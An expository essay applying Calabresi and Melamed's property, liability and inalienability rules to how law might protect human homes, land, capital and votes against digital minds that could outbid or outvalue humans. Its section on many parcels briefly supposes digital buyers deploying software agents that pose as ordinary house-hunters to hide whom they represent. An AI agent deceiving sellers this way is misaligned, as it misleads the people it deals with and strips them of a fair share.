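# Property rules and liability rules for human holdings claimed by digital minds

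## Entitlements and the three ways of protecting them

The law can protect what a person holds in three ways. A property rule forbids others to take it without the holder's consent, a liability rule lets them take it if they pay a price that a public body sets, and an inalienability rule bars the holder from selling it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, introduced these terms to deal with pollution, accidents and crime among human beings. They also apply to the newer question of how the law should protect human bodies, homes, land, capital and votes if digital minds (minds that run on computers) could pay more for them than their human holders, or gain more welfare from them.

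Suppose a family owns a house on two acres beside a power station, and a digital mind that can legally own money and land wants the plot for the machines it runs on. Similar plots sell for $400,000. The family likes the place and would not willingly sell for less than $600,000, its reservation price. The digital mind would pay up to $2 million.

Under a property rule, the digital mind must make an offer the family accepts. Any price between $600,000 and $2 million leaves both sides better off, and they bargain over how to divide the $1.4 million surplus, though the family may still refuse to sell.

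Under a liability rule, the digital mind doesn't need the family's agreement. A court sets a price of $400,000 based on what similar plots sell for, and the digital mind pays it and moves in. The surplus is still $1.4 million, but the digital mind now gains $1.6 million and the family loses $200,000 by its own valuation.

An inalienability rule keeps the family where it is, but it stops the family from accepting $1.9 million even if it wants to, so the surplus never arises.

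### Two decisions

All three outcomes presuppose that the land was the family's to begin with. Calabresi and Melamed treat whose land it is as a separate, earlier decision. Whenever people want incompatible things, such as noise and silence or a smoking chimney and clean air, a state has to choose whose claim will prevail. The winner has an entitlement, a legally backed claim to prevail over others in the use of something. The state then decides how to protect the entitlement and whether the holder may sell it.

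A state cannot avoid the first decision by abstaining, because if it does nothing, the stronger or shrewder party wins. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a cabbage patch owned by Taney. Marshall is bigger and wants a cabbage, and he will take one unless the state steps in. Common ownership does not help, because Taney, who is smaller, then needs the state to get him his share. Leaving an accident victim to bear his own loss is not neutral either, because the state is then protecting the injurer from the victim's friends.

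A footnote adds that "bigger" covers all of a person's resources, including brains and allies. Human neighbours differ only modestly in these resources, and Calabresi and Melamed concede that enforcement depends heavily on feelings of obligation. It is uncertain whether a digital mind would have such feelings. If it did not, and were also much shrewder than the family, the security of the family's title to the land would depend almost entirely on the state's willingness and ability to enforce it.

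The second decision is the main subject of their article, and the definitions deserve some care:

- A property rule protects an entitlement to the extent that anyone who wants to remove it from its holder must buy it in a voluntary transaction, at a value the seller agrees to.
- A liability rule protects it when someone else may destroy the entitlement by paying "an objectively determined value" for it. The holder's complaint that he would have asked for more makes no difference once a public body has set the figure.
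- An entitlement is inalienable to the extent that the law does not permit its transfer between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

The phrase "to the extent that" is there because protection comes in degrees, as does the state's involvement. Under a property rule, officials decide who starts with the entitlement and leave its value to the parties. Under a liability rule, they also determine its value. An inalienability rule goes further and restricts what the holder can do with his own entitlement, so it limits him as well as protecting him.

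The word "protects" doesn't fit liability rules well. In a retrospective on the article, *The shadow of 'The Cathedral'*, the legal scholar Carol Rose argues that an observer might not describe a homeowner who must put up with smoke in return for damages as having a protected entitlement. On this reading, she has a smaller entitlement, a property right subject to somebody else's option to buy. The family in the example would likewise own a house under a property rule, but under a liability rule it would own a house that a digital mind could take for $400,000.

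### Coase's result

The economist Ronald Coase showed that, under certain conditions, the first decision, about who starts with the land, does not settle who ends up using it. Coase (1960) begins *The Problem of Social Cost* by denying that such conflicts have a natural culprit. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Sparing the doctor would harm the confectioner, so Coase asks which harm is more serious. Similarly, if the family stays on the two acres, the digital mind goes without a site worth $2 million to it.

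His main illustration is a cattle-raiser whose steers wander onto a farmer's crops, where the herd ends up the same size whether or not the law makes the cattle-raiser liable for the damage. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crop a year and three destroy 6, at $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the third steer would earn its owner $4, a liable cattle-raiser pays the $3 and keeps it. One who is not liable also keeps it, because the farmer will offer him at most $3 to get rid of it. If the steer would earn only $2, a liable cattle-raiser will not keep it, and one who is not liable will give it up too, because the farmer can offer him between $2 and $3.

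The liability rule does change who pays. With three steers, a liable cattle-raiser pays the farmer $6 a year. If he is not liable, the farmer bears the $6 loss. The bargains Coase describes can also end the older use of the land. If a plot earns the farmer $2 a year and the cattle do $3 of damage to it, both men gain if the cattle-raiser pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to stop cultivating it.

If the family takes the farmer's place and bargaining costs nothing, the machines end up on the two acres whoever owns the land at the start, because the digital mind values it at $2 million and the family at $600,000. But the family leaves with at least $600,000 if it starts as owner, and with nothing if the digital mind does. Economists' assurance that resources will find their best use holds in both cases.

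Calabresi and Melamed point out a complication that matters more when one of the parties is poor. They call an arrangement efficient if no change to it would let the gainers compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But what people will pay depends on what they own, so each starting distribution of wealth has its own efficient arrangement. Suppose a less eager digital mind values the land at $500,000. A family that owns the land asks for $600,000, gets no such offer and stays. A family that does not own it and can raise only $250,000 cannot buy the digital mind out. Both results are efficient relative to their starting points, but the second leaves the family homeless. Scholars still disagree over whether the Coase theorem, as the result came to be known, includes the claim that the final use is the same in every case or only that it is efficient. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem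 at Sixty*, counts it among the most influential and most controversial ideas in postwar economics.

All of this assumes there are no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties to a deal, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that they keep to it. Coase calls the assumption very unrealistic. When there are such costs, a transfer goes ahead only if the gain exceeds them. If lawyers, surveys and months of negotiation over the two acres cost more than the $1.4 million surplus, the land would stay with whoever had it first. The initial entitlement would then determine how the land is used as well as how wealth is distributed.

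The closest evidence on whether digital minds would lower these costs concerns a different case, software agents that act for human buyers and sellers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect such agents to lower the costs of search, communication and contracting, but also to add congestion and make prices harder to read. They leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Calabresi and Melamed insist that "no transaction costs" has to include perfect knowledge, which easier communication would not provide. A digital mind that could draft a contract in a millisecond might still have to guess at the $600,000 that the home is worth to the family.

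### Four rules for one conflict

Either side of a conflict may hold the entitlement, and either a property rule or a liability rule may protect it, which gives four possibilities. Calabresi and Melamed set them out for a polluter, Taney, and his neighbour, Marshall.

Under rule one, Marshall can have the pollution stopped, and Taney may pollute only if Marshall agrees. Under rule two, Taney may pollute but must compensate Marshall for the damage. Under rule three, Taney may pollute freely, and Marshall can stop him only by paying the price Taney asks. Lawyers already knew these three rules, but Calabresi and Melamed noticed that the pattern required a fourth. Under rule four, Marshall may stop the pollution but must pay Taney compensation that a public body assesses.

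Here are the same four rules with the family in Marshall's position and the digital claimant in Taney's. The digital claimant is a digital mind, or a group of them, that wants a holding or has a moral claim to it. The figures are from the original example, and an official assessor correctly values the digital claimant's loss at $2 million.

| Rule | Who starts with the land | What the other side can do | What the family leaves with |
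|---|---|---|---|
| One | The family, under a property rule | The digital claimant may buy at a price the family accepts | Between $600,000 and $2 million |
| Two | The family, under a liability rule | The digital claimant may take the land for the official price | $400,000 |
| Three | The digital claimant, under a property rule | The family may buy at a price the digital claimant accepts | Nothing |
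| Four | The digital claimant, under a liability rule | The family may keep the land by paying the official price of $2 million | Nothing |

The machines occupy the land in every row. Rule four lets the family force the digital claimant to give way, but a family that can raise $250,000 will never use it.

This reverses the case for which Calabresi and Melamed recommended rule four. They imagined a factory that burns cheap coal, employs low-paid workers, sells mostly to the poor and dirties the air of a wealthy district. Stopping the factory, or making it pay damages, might cost the workers their jobs. Letting it keep burning cheap coal might leave a worse harm in place, because the homeowners could not organise to pay it to stop. Under rule four, the wealthy homeowners can make the factory burn better coal but must cover the expense themselves. Between a human family and a much richer digital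 claimant, money goes from the richer party to the poorer only when the family starts with the entitlement, as under rules one and two.

One possible reason to give the entitlement to the digital claimant is that it might be a super-beneficiary, a being superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, so the land would do more good if the claimant held it. Calabresi and Melamed would place this reason under one of their three headings for choosing who is entitled: economic efficiency, preferences about distribution, and "other justice reasons", a residual category that they admit they find hard to fill.

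Efficiency alone gives a reason to favour the human holders. Suppose that Taney could easily buy out all his neighbours, but they could not easily club together to buy him out, since each would hope that the others would pay. If nobody knows who can avoid the harm more cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would give the entitlement to the neighbours, because Taney could correct a mistake by buying it from them, whereas they could not easily correct the opposite mistake. A digital claimant would be in Taney's position if it could negotiate with ten thousand households at once and the households could not organise a joint offer. The argument assumes that no owner would hold out by refusing a price above their reservation price to capture more of the surplus, but among ten thousand households some probably would.

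Rose states the advice that later writers took from the article, which is to use property rules when the parties can find each other and bargain cheaply, and liability rules when they cannot. One family and one digital buyer can do both, so this advice gives little support to the $400,000 taking in row two.

### A feedlot and a retirement town

Rose remarks that an Arizona judge arrived at something very close to rule four just as the article was appearing. The dispute, which led to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co* (1972), concerned a cattle feedlot near a retirement community about 15 miles west of Phoenix.

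Farming there went back to about 1911. The feedlots that Spur later bought opened in 1956, in an area well suited to the business, and by 1959 there were 25 cattle pens or dairies within seven miles. That year the developer Del Webb began to plan Sun City, a new town on about 20,000 acres of farmland. It paid $15 million for the land, or $750 an acre, which was much cheaper than land near the city. Spur and Webb then expanded towards each other, with Spur growing from 35 acres to 114 by 1962 and Webb building south until buyers began to object to the smell. By the time of the lawsuit Spur was feeding 20,000 to 30,000 cattle, and 30,000 produce over a million pounds of wet manure a day. Webb complained that more than 1,300 of its lots were unfit to sell as housing.

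The court found that the feedlot had become a public nuisance and ordered it to close permanently, but required Webb to indemnify Spur for a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or shutting down. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest, *Spur Indus., Inc. v. Del E. Webb Dev. Co* (1972), Webb owed this payment because it had, with foresight, brought a population into a previously agricultural area. The newcomer could therefore stop the older activity by paying an amount set by a court.

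Calabresi and Melamed had explained why courts seldom reach such a result. When many people benefit from stopping a nuisance, a judge has to work out how much each should contribute, and some will deny that they benefit at all. In the Arizona case, the court had only one developer to charge, and the residents of Sun City were not parties.

They also observed that rule four respects whatever claim in justice attaches to being there first. In *Spur*, the feedlot was there first, so Webb had to pay its removal costs, but the feedlot still had to leave and got no share of what Webb gained from the rescued lots. In a conflict over land between humans and digital minds, the humans would ordinarily be in the feedlot's position. If a court treated a human settlement as a nuisance to the digital minds that had built up around it, then under the reasoning in *Spur* the residents would get their moving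 expenses but could not stay.

### One house, several rules

The same thing is usually protected by more than one rule, depending on who wants it and how they try to get it. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of Taney's house. If Marshall wants to buy it, a property rule applies, and Taney can refuse. If the government wants it for a public purpose, it can take the house by eminent domain (compulsory purchase), which is a liability rule. If Taney is drunk or mentally incompetent, he cannot legally sell the house, so it is inalienable for the time being.

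Which rule protects the family's home against a digital mind therefore depends on what the digital mind does. It might make an offer, persuade a government to take the land on its behalf, or damage the house by accident, and a legal system could treat each of these differently. The rule might even depend on how persuasive the digital mind is. The law already refuses to enforce some contracts that people sign under undue influence, and an owner who faces a buyer far more skilled than any human salesman may be in a position closer to drunken Taney's.

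Anything to which a human is entitled counts here as a holding, and five kinds of holding differ enough to need separate treatment.

The body is the clearest case of mixed protection. Calabresi and Melamed point out that a society may forbid people to sell their kidneys and still award compensation to someone who loses a kidney in a car crash.

The vote is a holding that its owner may use but not sell. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that what a person gets from his vote may depend on others not having more votes than he does. If so, every sale would harm people who took no part in it. They also doubt that money could replace a vote, because nobody can say today what its future benefits will cost.

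Homes and land already fall under all three rules, as Taney's house does. The gap between the official price and the owner's reservation price is also likely to be widest for such property, because people grow attached to places.

Financial capital, such as savings and shares, is easier to replace. One share in a company is as good as another, so a holder who receives the market price can usually buy back what he lost. Who owns the capital at the start matters more, because its owners receive the income from it for as long as they keep it.

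The means of subsistence are food, water, energy and the income to buy them. Calabresi and Melamed discuss "merit goods", of which a society wants everybody to have some minimum, and they expect such a society to begin by giving people an entitlement to that minimum. Without that entitlement, most people own very little of their subsistence in advance and buy it week by week. A property rule can protect a family's house, but it does not protect the family from rising prices. A digital claimant that outbids humans for farmland or electricity can make the family pay more for food and power without taking anything it owns.

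## How digital minds could outbid or outvalue humans

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, a human's monthly energy would support 120 mind-months, and a digital mind could live for a month on the energy a human uses in six hours.

If a month of digital life is about as good as a month of human life, the digital minds would outvalue the human, meaning that they would gain more welfare from the energy, whatever anyone could pay for it. They might also outbid the human by being willing and able to pay more. Suppose that humans and digital minds earn the same monthly wage for the same work, and that energy is all they need to buy. Employers will keep buying energy to run more digital workers until running one for a month costs as much as its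 work is worth. At that price, a human who works for a month can afford enough energy to live for six hours. Shulman and Bostrom make the general point that if people keep producing digital minds until wages only just cover the cost of running them, those wages may be too low for a human to survive on.

The ratio of 120 is an illustration, not an estimate. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little argument that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than humans. They do point out that computer hardware has become far cheaper, that virtual goods tend to cost less than houses and transport, and that pollution and disease would not affect a digital mind.

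### Where the money would come from

A digital mind could become richer than most humans without taking anything from them. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, lists ways AI agents could gain command over resources within the existing system of property rights: they might own some at the start, be more productive, or be more patient. Patience alone can make an owner rich. Human savers have to spend some of their money on food, but an owner who spent nothing could turn $10,000 into more than $1.3 million in a century at a 5% return. That would be enough to outbid the family for its two acres at today's prices.

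According to the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek's framework describes both humans and intelligent machines as goal-oriented entities that absorb scarce resources. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers agents that plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little human oversight. If the law let such an agent keep its earnings, it could bid for land whether or not it felt anything or had a welfare of its own.

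This competition would affect some holdings more than others. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence will make computers, robots and human labour cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. The supply of land is the hardest to increase, although high prices encourage people to build upwards and might eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth. Landowners who cannot be forced to sell would gain from higher prices, while a family that rents its home and lives on wages would lose as rents rose relative to wages. Korinek also describes a more hopeful case, in which machines are productive enough to be symbiotic with humans instead of competing with them for resources.

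### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

The idea of outvaluing comes from a problem for utilitarians. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain so much more from each sacrifice than other people lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. Shulman and Bostrom replace this pejorative name with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is extremely efficient at turning resources into well-being. They add the term "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests count for more even when they are no stronger than a human's.

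Suppose that losing the two acres would distress a digital mind exactly as much as it would distress the family. If that mind were a super-patient, it would still have the better claim, because its distress would count for more morally. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being could exist. Some hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing can exceed it, while Shelly Kagan argues that status depends on psychological capacities, which could reach superhuman levels. Shulman and Bostrom mostly set the question aside, because their argument needs only the weaker assumption that a digital mind could matter as much as a human.

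"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways digital minds could get superhuman amounts of welfare from resources. One is low living costs, and four others are closely relevant to what humans own.

Copying is the most familiar way digital minds could outbid or outvalue humans. Given the hardware, anyone can duplicate software quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow in a few years as much as a human population does over centuries. Such a population could always use more electricity to add members, even though each existing member might soon have all it could use. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the population's claims to transfer payments would be effectively insatiable.

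By running faster, a single digital mind could keep benefiting as it gets richer. Computer circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. Until the technology nears its limits, doubling the spending on hardware would nearly double a mind's speed, and so nearly double the amount of life it experiences per calendar year. A human who doubles her wealth does not come close to doubling her lifespan. The gains from speed also matter to people who deny that we have any duty to create new happy beings, because the mind that benefits already exists.

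Hedonic range is the more speculative idea that digital minds could feel pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue that natural selection favored extreme pains more than extreme pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal affects those chances nearly as much. An engineer would not face that constraint. The Forum post questions whether the greatest possible pleasure differs between conscious individuals, because it is hard to say what would make one being's pleasure more intense than another's. A commenter replied that one could make a digital copy of a human brain and alter it step by step to intensify its experiences, which would at least give the comparison a starting point.

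The last path is to have preferences that are easy to satisfy. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind whose only desire is that there be at least fourteen stars, and it would be perfectly satisfied from its first moment. Such a mind counts as a super-beneficiary, but it has almost no claim to anybody's land. A claim to a holding depends on how much good the next acre or kilowatt-hour would do, and neither would do this mind any good. The land would produce more welfare only if someone used it to run more minds of this kind, and that is a reason to hand it over only if there is a reason to create those minds.

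### One mind or a population

The Forum post argues that copying does not really belong on the list, and that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds might outweigh humans. Each mind might be better than a human at turning resources into welfare, or there might be a great many of them. Only minds of the first kind fit the definition of a super-beneficiary.

The difference matters a good deal for holdings. Suppose that a town contains 1,000 people and a million digital minds, and that each person and each digital mind needs the same amount of energy and gets the same enjoyment from it. The digital minds have a thousand times as much welfare in total, but moving a unit of energy from a human to a digital mind adds nothing, because one loses what the other gains. If each digital mind needed only 1/120 of the energy, the same transfer would add a net 119 units of welfare for each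 unit the human lost. The objection is therefore correct, since human holdings would not necessarily do more good in digital hands just because digital minds are more numerous. The post allows that the error may be minor, a matter of putting a subsection in the wrong place.

Human holdings would still be at risk if a society divided things equally, because digital minds could far outnumber humans. If each mind got one share, the 1,000 people in the town would get about 0.1% of whatever the town distributed, regardless of how efficient the digital minds were.

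An equal division also requires counting the minds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval that would span several orders of magnitude. His definition covers AI systems with features such as stable goals, a coherent personality and an ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. He counts them largely by the roles they fill. If one model on one cluster of chips is a virtual friend to a hundred people, he counts a hundred minds, so giving each mind a share would allot them far more than giving each model a share.

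Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, ten copies could gain ten times the welfare of one, even if the law treated them as a single owner.

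### What specialists expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely these developments are. They were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

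The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The median probabilities by date were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to say how fast digital minds' total capacity for welfare would grow. The median answers were five years to match a billion humans and ten years to match a trillion. Some participants expected far slower growth, so the average for a billion humans was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

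Participants expected much less from exceptional individuals. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. Some participants saw no commercial reason to build such minds. Others doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, or that "1,000 times" is a meaningful measure of capacity for welfare.

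These answers suggest that if digital minds outweigh humans soon, it will be mainly because they are numerous, which on its own is a poor reason for transferring human holdings to them. But Caviola and Saad use "super-beneficiary" for a mind that can gain a great deal, whereas Shulman and Bostrom use it for one that gains a lot per unit of resources. A mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare and 1/120 of a human's energy needs would be a super-beneficiary only in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. The survey contains little about running costs, but one view it records is that digital minds will start out about as energy-efficient as humans at producing consciousness and improve from there, in which case the ratio of human to digital energy needs would start close to 1 rather than at 120.

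The sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Most participants reported some connection to communities such as effective altruism, the forum LessWrong or AI safety, and Caviola and Saad warn that this may have raised the estimates. They compare their results with a larger survey of 582 AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which the median probability of AI with subjective experience was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked slightly different questions, but it doesn't suggest that a broader group would dismiss the premise.

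### When money and welfare come apart

The digital claimant in the example of the two acres would pay up to $2 million. That figure doesn't measure how much welfare the claimant would gain from the land. A claimant can be willing to pay a lot for land that would add little to its welfare, or only a little for land that would add a lot.

| | Would gain more welfare from the plot than the family | Would gain no more welfare than the family |
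|---|---|---|
| Can pay more than the family | A wealthy digital mind with an intensely happy life: outbids and outvalues the family | A trading program with $2 million and no experiences: only outbids the family |
| Cannot pay more than the family | A newly copied mind with $50 and an intensely happy life: only outvalues the family | A simple assistant program with no money and no experiences: does neither |

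The poor, happy mind in the lower left is plausible. If copying drives wages down to the cost of running a mind, a whole population could live well from day to day and own nothing.

Under a liability rule open to private takers, only the two claimants in the top row can take the house, because only they can pay the official price of $400,000, regardless of how much welfare each claimant would gain. If the trading program takes it, an economist may count a surplus of $1.4 million, but the family is worse off and the program gains no welfare. The transfer raises welfare only if some person or digital mind shares in the program's profits and gains more than the family loses. The poor super-beneficiary has the strongest moral case of the four but gets nothing from the rule because it cannot pay.

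A government could take the house by eminent domain on behalf of a poor digital mind, pay the family $400,000 out of public funds and hand over the site. But a government with $400,000 to spend on the digital mind could usually rent servers from a willing seller instead, so the power to take this particular house would matter only if suitable sites were very scarce. Taxation is more direct, because it can move any amount from the family to the digital mind, and the family receives no official price in return.

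The two kinds of claimant therefore threaten human owners in different ways. A claimant that outbids them can harm them where private parties may take holdings at a set price, or where humans have to buy what they need. A claimant that only outvalues them can harm them through public decisions about taxes, welfare payments and resources that nobody owns yet, especially if digital minds can vote. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, many non-utilitarian theories forbid redistributing other people's possessions to whoever would benefit most, but this does not settle who should receive state aid.

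### 0.01% for humans

On a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom look for something better by comparing three divisions:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways to divide resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, which are digital minds that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do. Policy (A) gives everything to humans, (B) gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and (C) gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The paper argues that (C) is about 99.99% as good as (B) for someone who wants the greatest total welfare. From an ordinary human point of view, (C) may be more than 90% as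 good as (A), because digital minds could create so much wealth that even a tiny fraction of it would be a great deal.

The attraction of (C) is clearest to people who do not yet know which side will prevail. A coin toss between (A) and (B) would give each side an even chance of getting everything it wants or almost nothing, while (C) guarantees each side nearly everything it wants. Shulman and Bostrom add that the compromise hedges against moral error and respects people's differing moral views.

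The 90% is the weakest part of the argument. The Forum post remarks that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they arrive at it, and supposes that they are relying on extra wealth mattering less and less to people who are already rich. How much less makes an enormous difference:

- Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount to human welfare. Receiving 0.01% instead of everything costs humans four of these steps. They keep 90% of the possible improvement over today only if the economy grows to 10^40 times its present size.
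- Suppose instead that human welfare has a ceiling, and each doubling of wealth halves the remaining distance to it. An economy 100,000 times the present size is then enough. It would make humans ten times as rich as they are now, which closes 90% of the distance.

On either assumption, humans with a 0.01% share would be poorer than they are today unless the economy grew at least 10,000-fold. The post also notes that Bostrom himself had earlier suggested that a society with digital minds might invent expensive new ways for humans to reach very high levels of well-being, in which case the difference between a 0.01% share and a 100% share could matter greatly to them.

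The argument does not depend on the exact figure of 0.01%. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares for humanity, and they think the larger ones are harder to defend. One is a fantastically good life for everybody. Another is a quadrillionth of the resources of the accessible universe for each person, which is 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. The largest is a significant fraction, such as 10%, for the humanity that exists at the time.

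Whatever share humans keep would have to be protected from later claims. Once digital minds hold 99.99% of everything, the remaining 0.01% could still support a vast number of them, and the reasons for transferring the first part apply to the rest. Bostrom and Shulman also worry about how often expropriations might happen. If digital minds thought a thousand times faster than humans and expropriations came once a century in their subjective time, there would be one about every five weeks, and a person who lived to eighty would go through some 800 of them. As one remedy, they proposed in the earlier paper creating mostly digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, though they recognise that designing minds to consent may itself be wrong.

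The compromise is meant to preserve human property rights, but it does not specify which rule would protect them. A property rule would not stop the human share from shrinking, because some owners would choose to sell. A liability rule could leave humans holding money instead of land. Only an inalienability rule would keep the share itself under human ownership.

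## Property rules: transfer only at the owner's price

An owner who sells under a property rule at least sets the terms. The family with the two acres can turn down $590,000 because the place is worth $600,000 to it. It can turn down $1 million in the hope of more, or refuse every offer because it doesn't want a server hall in the garden, and it doesn't have to explain why.

### What the veto is worth

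Calabresi and Melamed call the owner's power to refuse a sale a veto. It is useful partly because officials can badly misjudge what land is worth to its owner. Suppose Taney says that his tract is worth $12,000 to him, although several neighbours have sold identical tracts for $10,000. A court cannot easily tell whether he is bluffing or loves the place, but under a property rule it doesn't need to. Taney can keep his land until somebody pays $12,000, though he risks losing a good sale if he is bluffing.

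The veto also brings the owner a share of the surplus, because a buyer who needs consent has to pay for it. An equal split of the $1.4 million surplus on the two acres would give the family $1.3 million for its house. But the share depends on how badly the buyer needs that particular plot, so the veto protects the home of someone with an ordinary plot without making them rich. If the digital mind could spend $400,000 on another site worth $1.7 million to it, for a gain of $1.3 million, it would pay at most $700,000 for the family's land, which is only $100,000 above the family's reservation price. If the other site were just as good as the family's, the digital mind would buy that one and the family would stay where it is.

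The veto protects owners less when they are poor. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. Similarly, if the family had a large hospital bill due next month, it might accept $450,000 for the house even though it loves the house as much as ever.

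### A thousand parcels

A property rule works well with one seller and one buyer. Calabresi and Melamed worry mainly about land with many owners. They imagine a tract called Guidacres, where 1,000 people each own an identical parcel. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 residents of a neighbouring town would each pay $100 for a park there, or $10 million in all. The park would create a surplus of $2 million, but under a property rule it may never open.

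The trouble is that owners can hold out for more, since each can guess that the town would pay over $8,000 a parcel. If 167 of the 1,000 owners demand $20,000 each, the total price passes $10 million even if everybody else sells at $8,000. A single owner can have the same effect by demanding a little over $2 million.

Now suppose that the buyers are digital minds that value the same land at $1 billion.

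| | The town | The digital buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the owners | $8 million | $8 million |
| Value to the buyers | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Surplus | $2 million | $992 million |
| Highest average price the buyers could pay per parcel | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Most that one holdout could get if all the others sold at $8,000 | $2,008,000 | $992,008,000 |

The larger surplus makes it much easier to pay owners who are sincerely attached to their property. Paying an owner who truly would not leave for less than $500,000 would use up a quarter of the town's surplus, but very little of the digital buyers' surplus.

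It does much less to discourage bluffing, because there is also more to hold out for. Suppose every owner asks for $8,000 plus 0.15% of the surplus. Among a thousand owners, the demands above $8,000 add up to 150% of the surplus, so the sale fails whether the surplus is $2 million or $992 million. Rich buyers fare better only if owners' demands grow more slowly than the surplus, or if the buyers can spend money to overcome the bluffing. Calabresi and Melamed suppose that $500,000 of advertising and cocktail parties might convince the owners that no sale will occur unless they reveal their true valuations. That would cost the town a quarter of its $2 million surplus, and the digital buyers about 0.05% of their $992 million surplus.

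The town also has to deal with freeloaders, who may claim that the park is worth only $50 to them, or nothing. Independent digital minds that wanted to share the site might have the same problem, but a single digital mind buying for itself would not.

Buyers can also avoid holdouts through secrecy. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously, which kept sellers from raising their prices. Digital buyers could send out a thousand software agents, each posing as an ordinary house-hunter and offering $10,000. If every owner accepted, the buyers would gain $990 million and the owners would gain $2 million between them, or about 0.2% of the surplus. Each owner would have consented to the price without knowing what the land was worth to the buyers. A law requiring agents to disclose whom they represent would give the owners a better chance of a large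 payment, but it would also bring back the holdouts.

### Whether AI agents would make compulsion unnecessary

If software made bargaining easy, the usual reason for allowing compulsory transfer would be much weaker. Krier believes AI agents could do this. He imagines everybody has a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all day. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would have to find the price at which every nearby homeowner would agree. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price.

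To deal with holdouts, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns these entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every seller receives the same clearing price. Krier argues that homeowners do best by entering their true minimum, because an inflated entry might prevent the sale but could not increase the payment.

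This holds only if the entries do not influence the price. Suppose the town offers a flat $10,000 for each of the 1,000 parcels in Guidacres. An owner who would accept $8,000 gains nothing by entering $11,000. But if 999 owners would accept $8,000 and one, Taney, sincerely wants $12,000, the offer fails, even though the parcels together are worth only $8,004,000 to their owners. Raising the flat price to $12,000 would cost $12 million, more than the park is worth. Paying $12,000 to Taney alone would give every other owner a reason to enter $12,000 too.

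The club would work better for the digital buyers. They could offer everybody $100,000, which would satisfy Taney and leave them $900 million. It would still fail if a single owner sincerely wanted more than that.

Krier proposes two further remedies for owners who name absurd prices. One is to tax them on the price they claim, so someone who tries to block a development by valuing his home at $10 million must pay tax on $10 million. The other is to make any coalition that vetoes a project compensate everyone else who loses out, such as people who would have paid lower rents. Both would discourage holdouts, but an owner who has to pay for refusing has less than a full veto. If the second remedy covered the losses of digital minds, the family could owe up to $1.4 million for staying in its own house.

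AI agents might even make it easier to hold out. People usually want to finish negotiating because their time is valuable. Shahidi and colleagues note that an AI agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can conduct many negotiations at once and for longer. An owner whose agent can keep refusing for ten years at almost no cost has less reason to settle. Shahidi and colleagues also recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making it easier to search, which largely did not happen.

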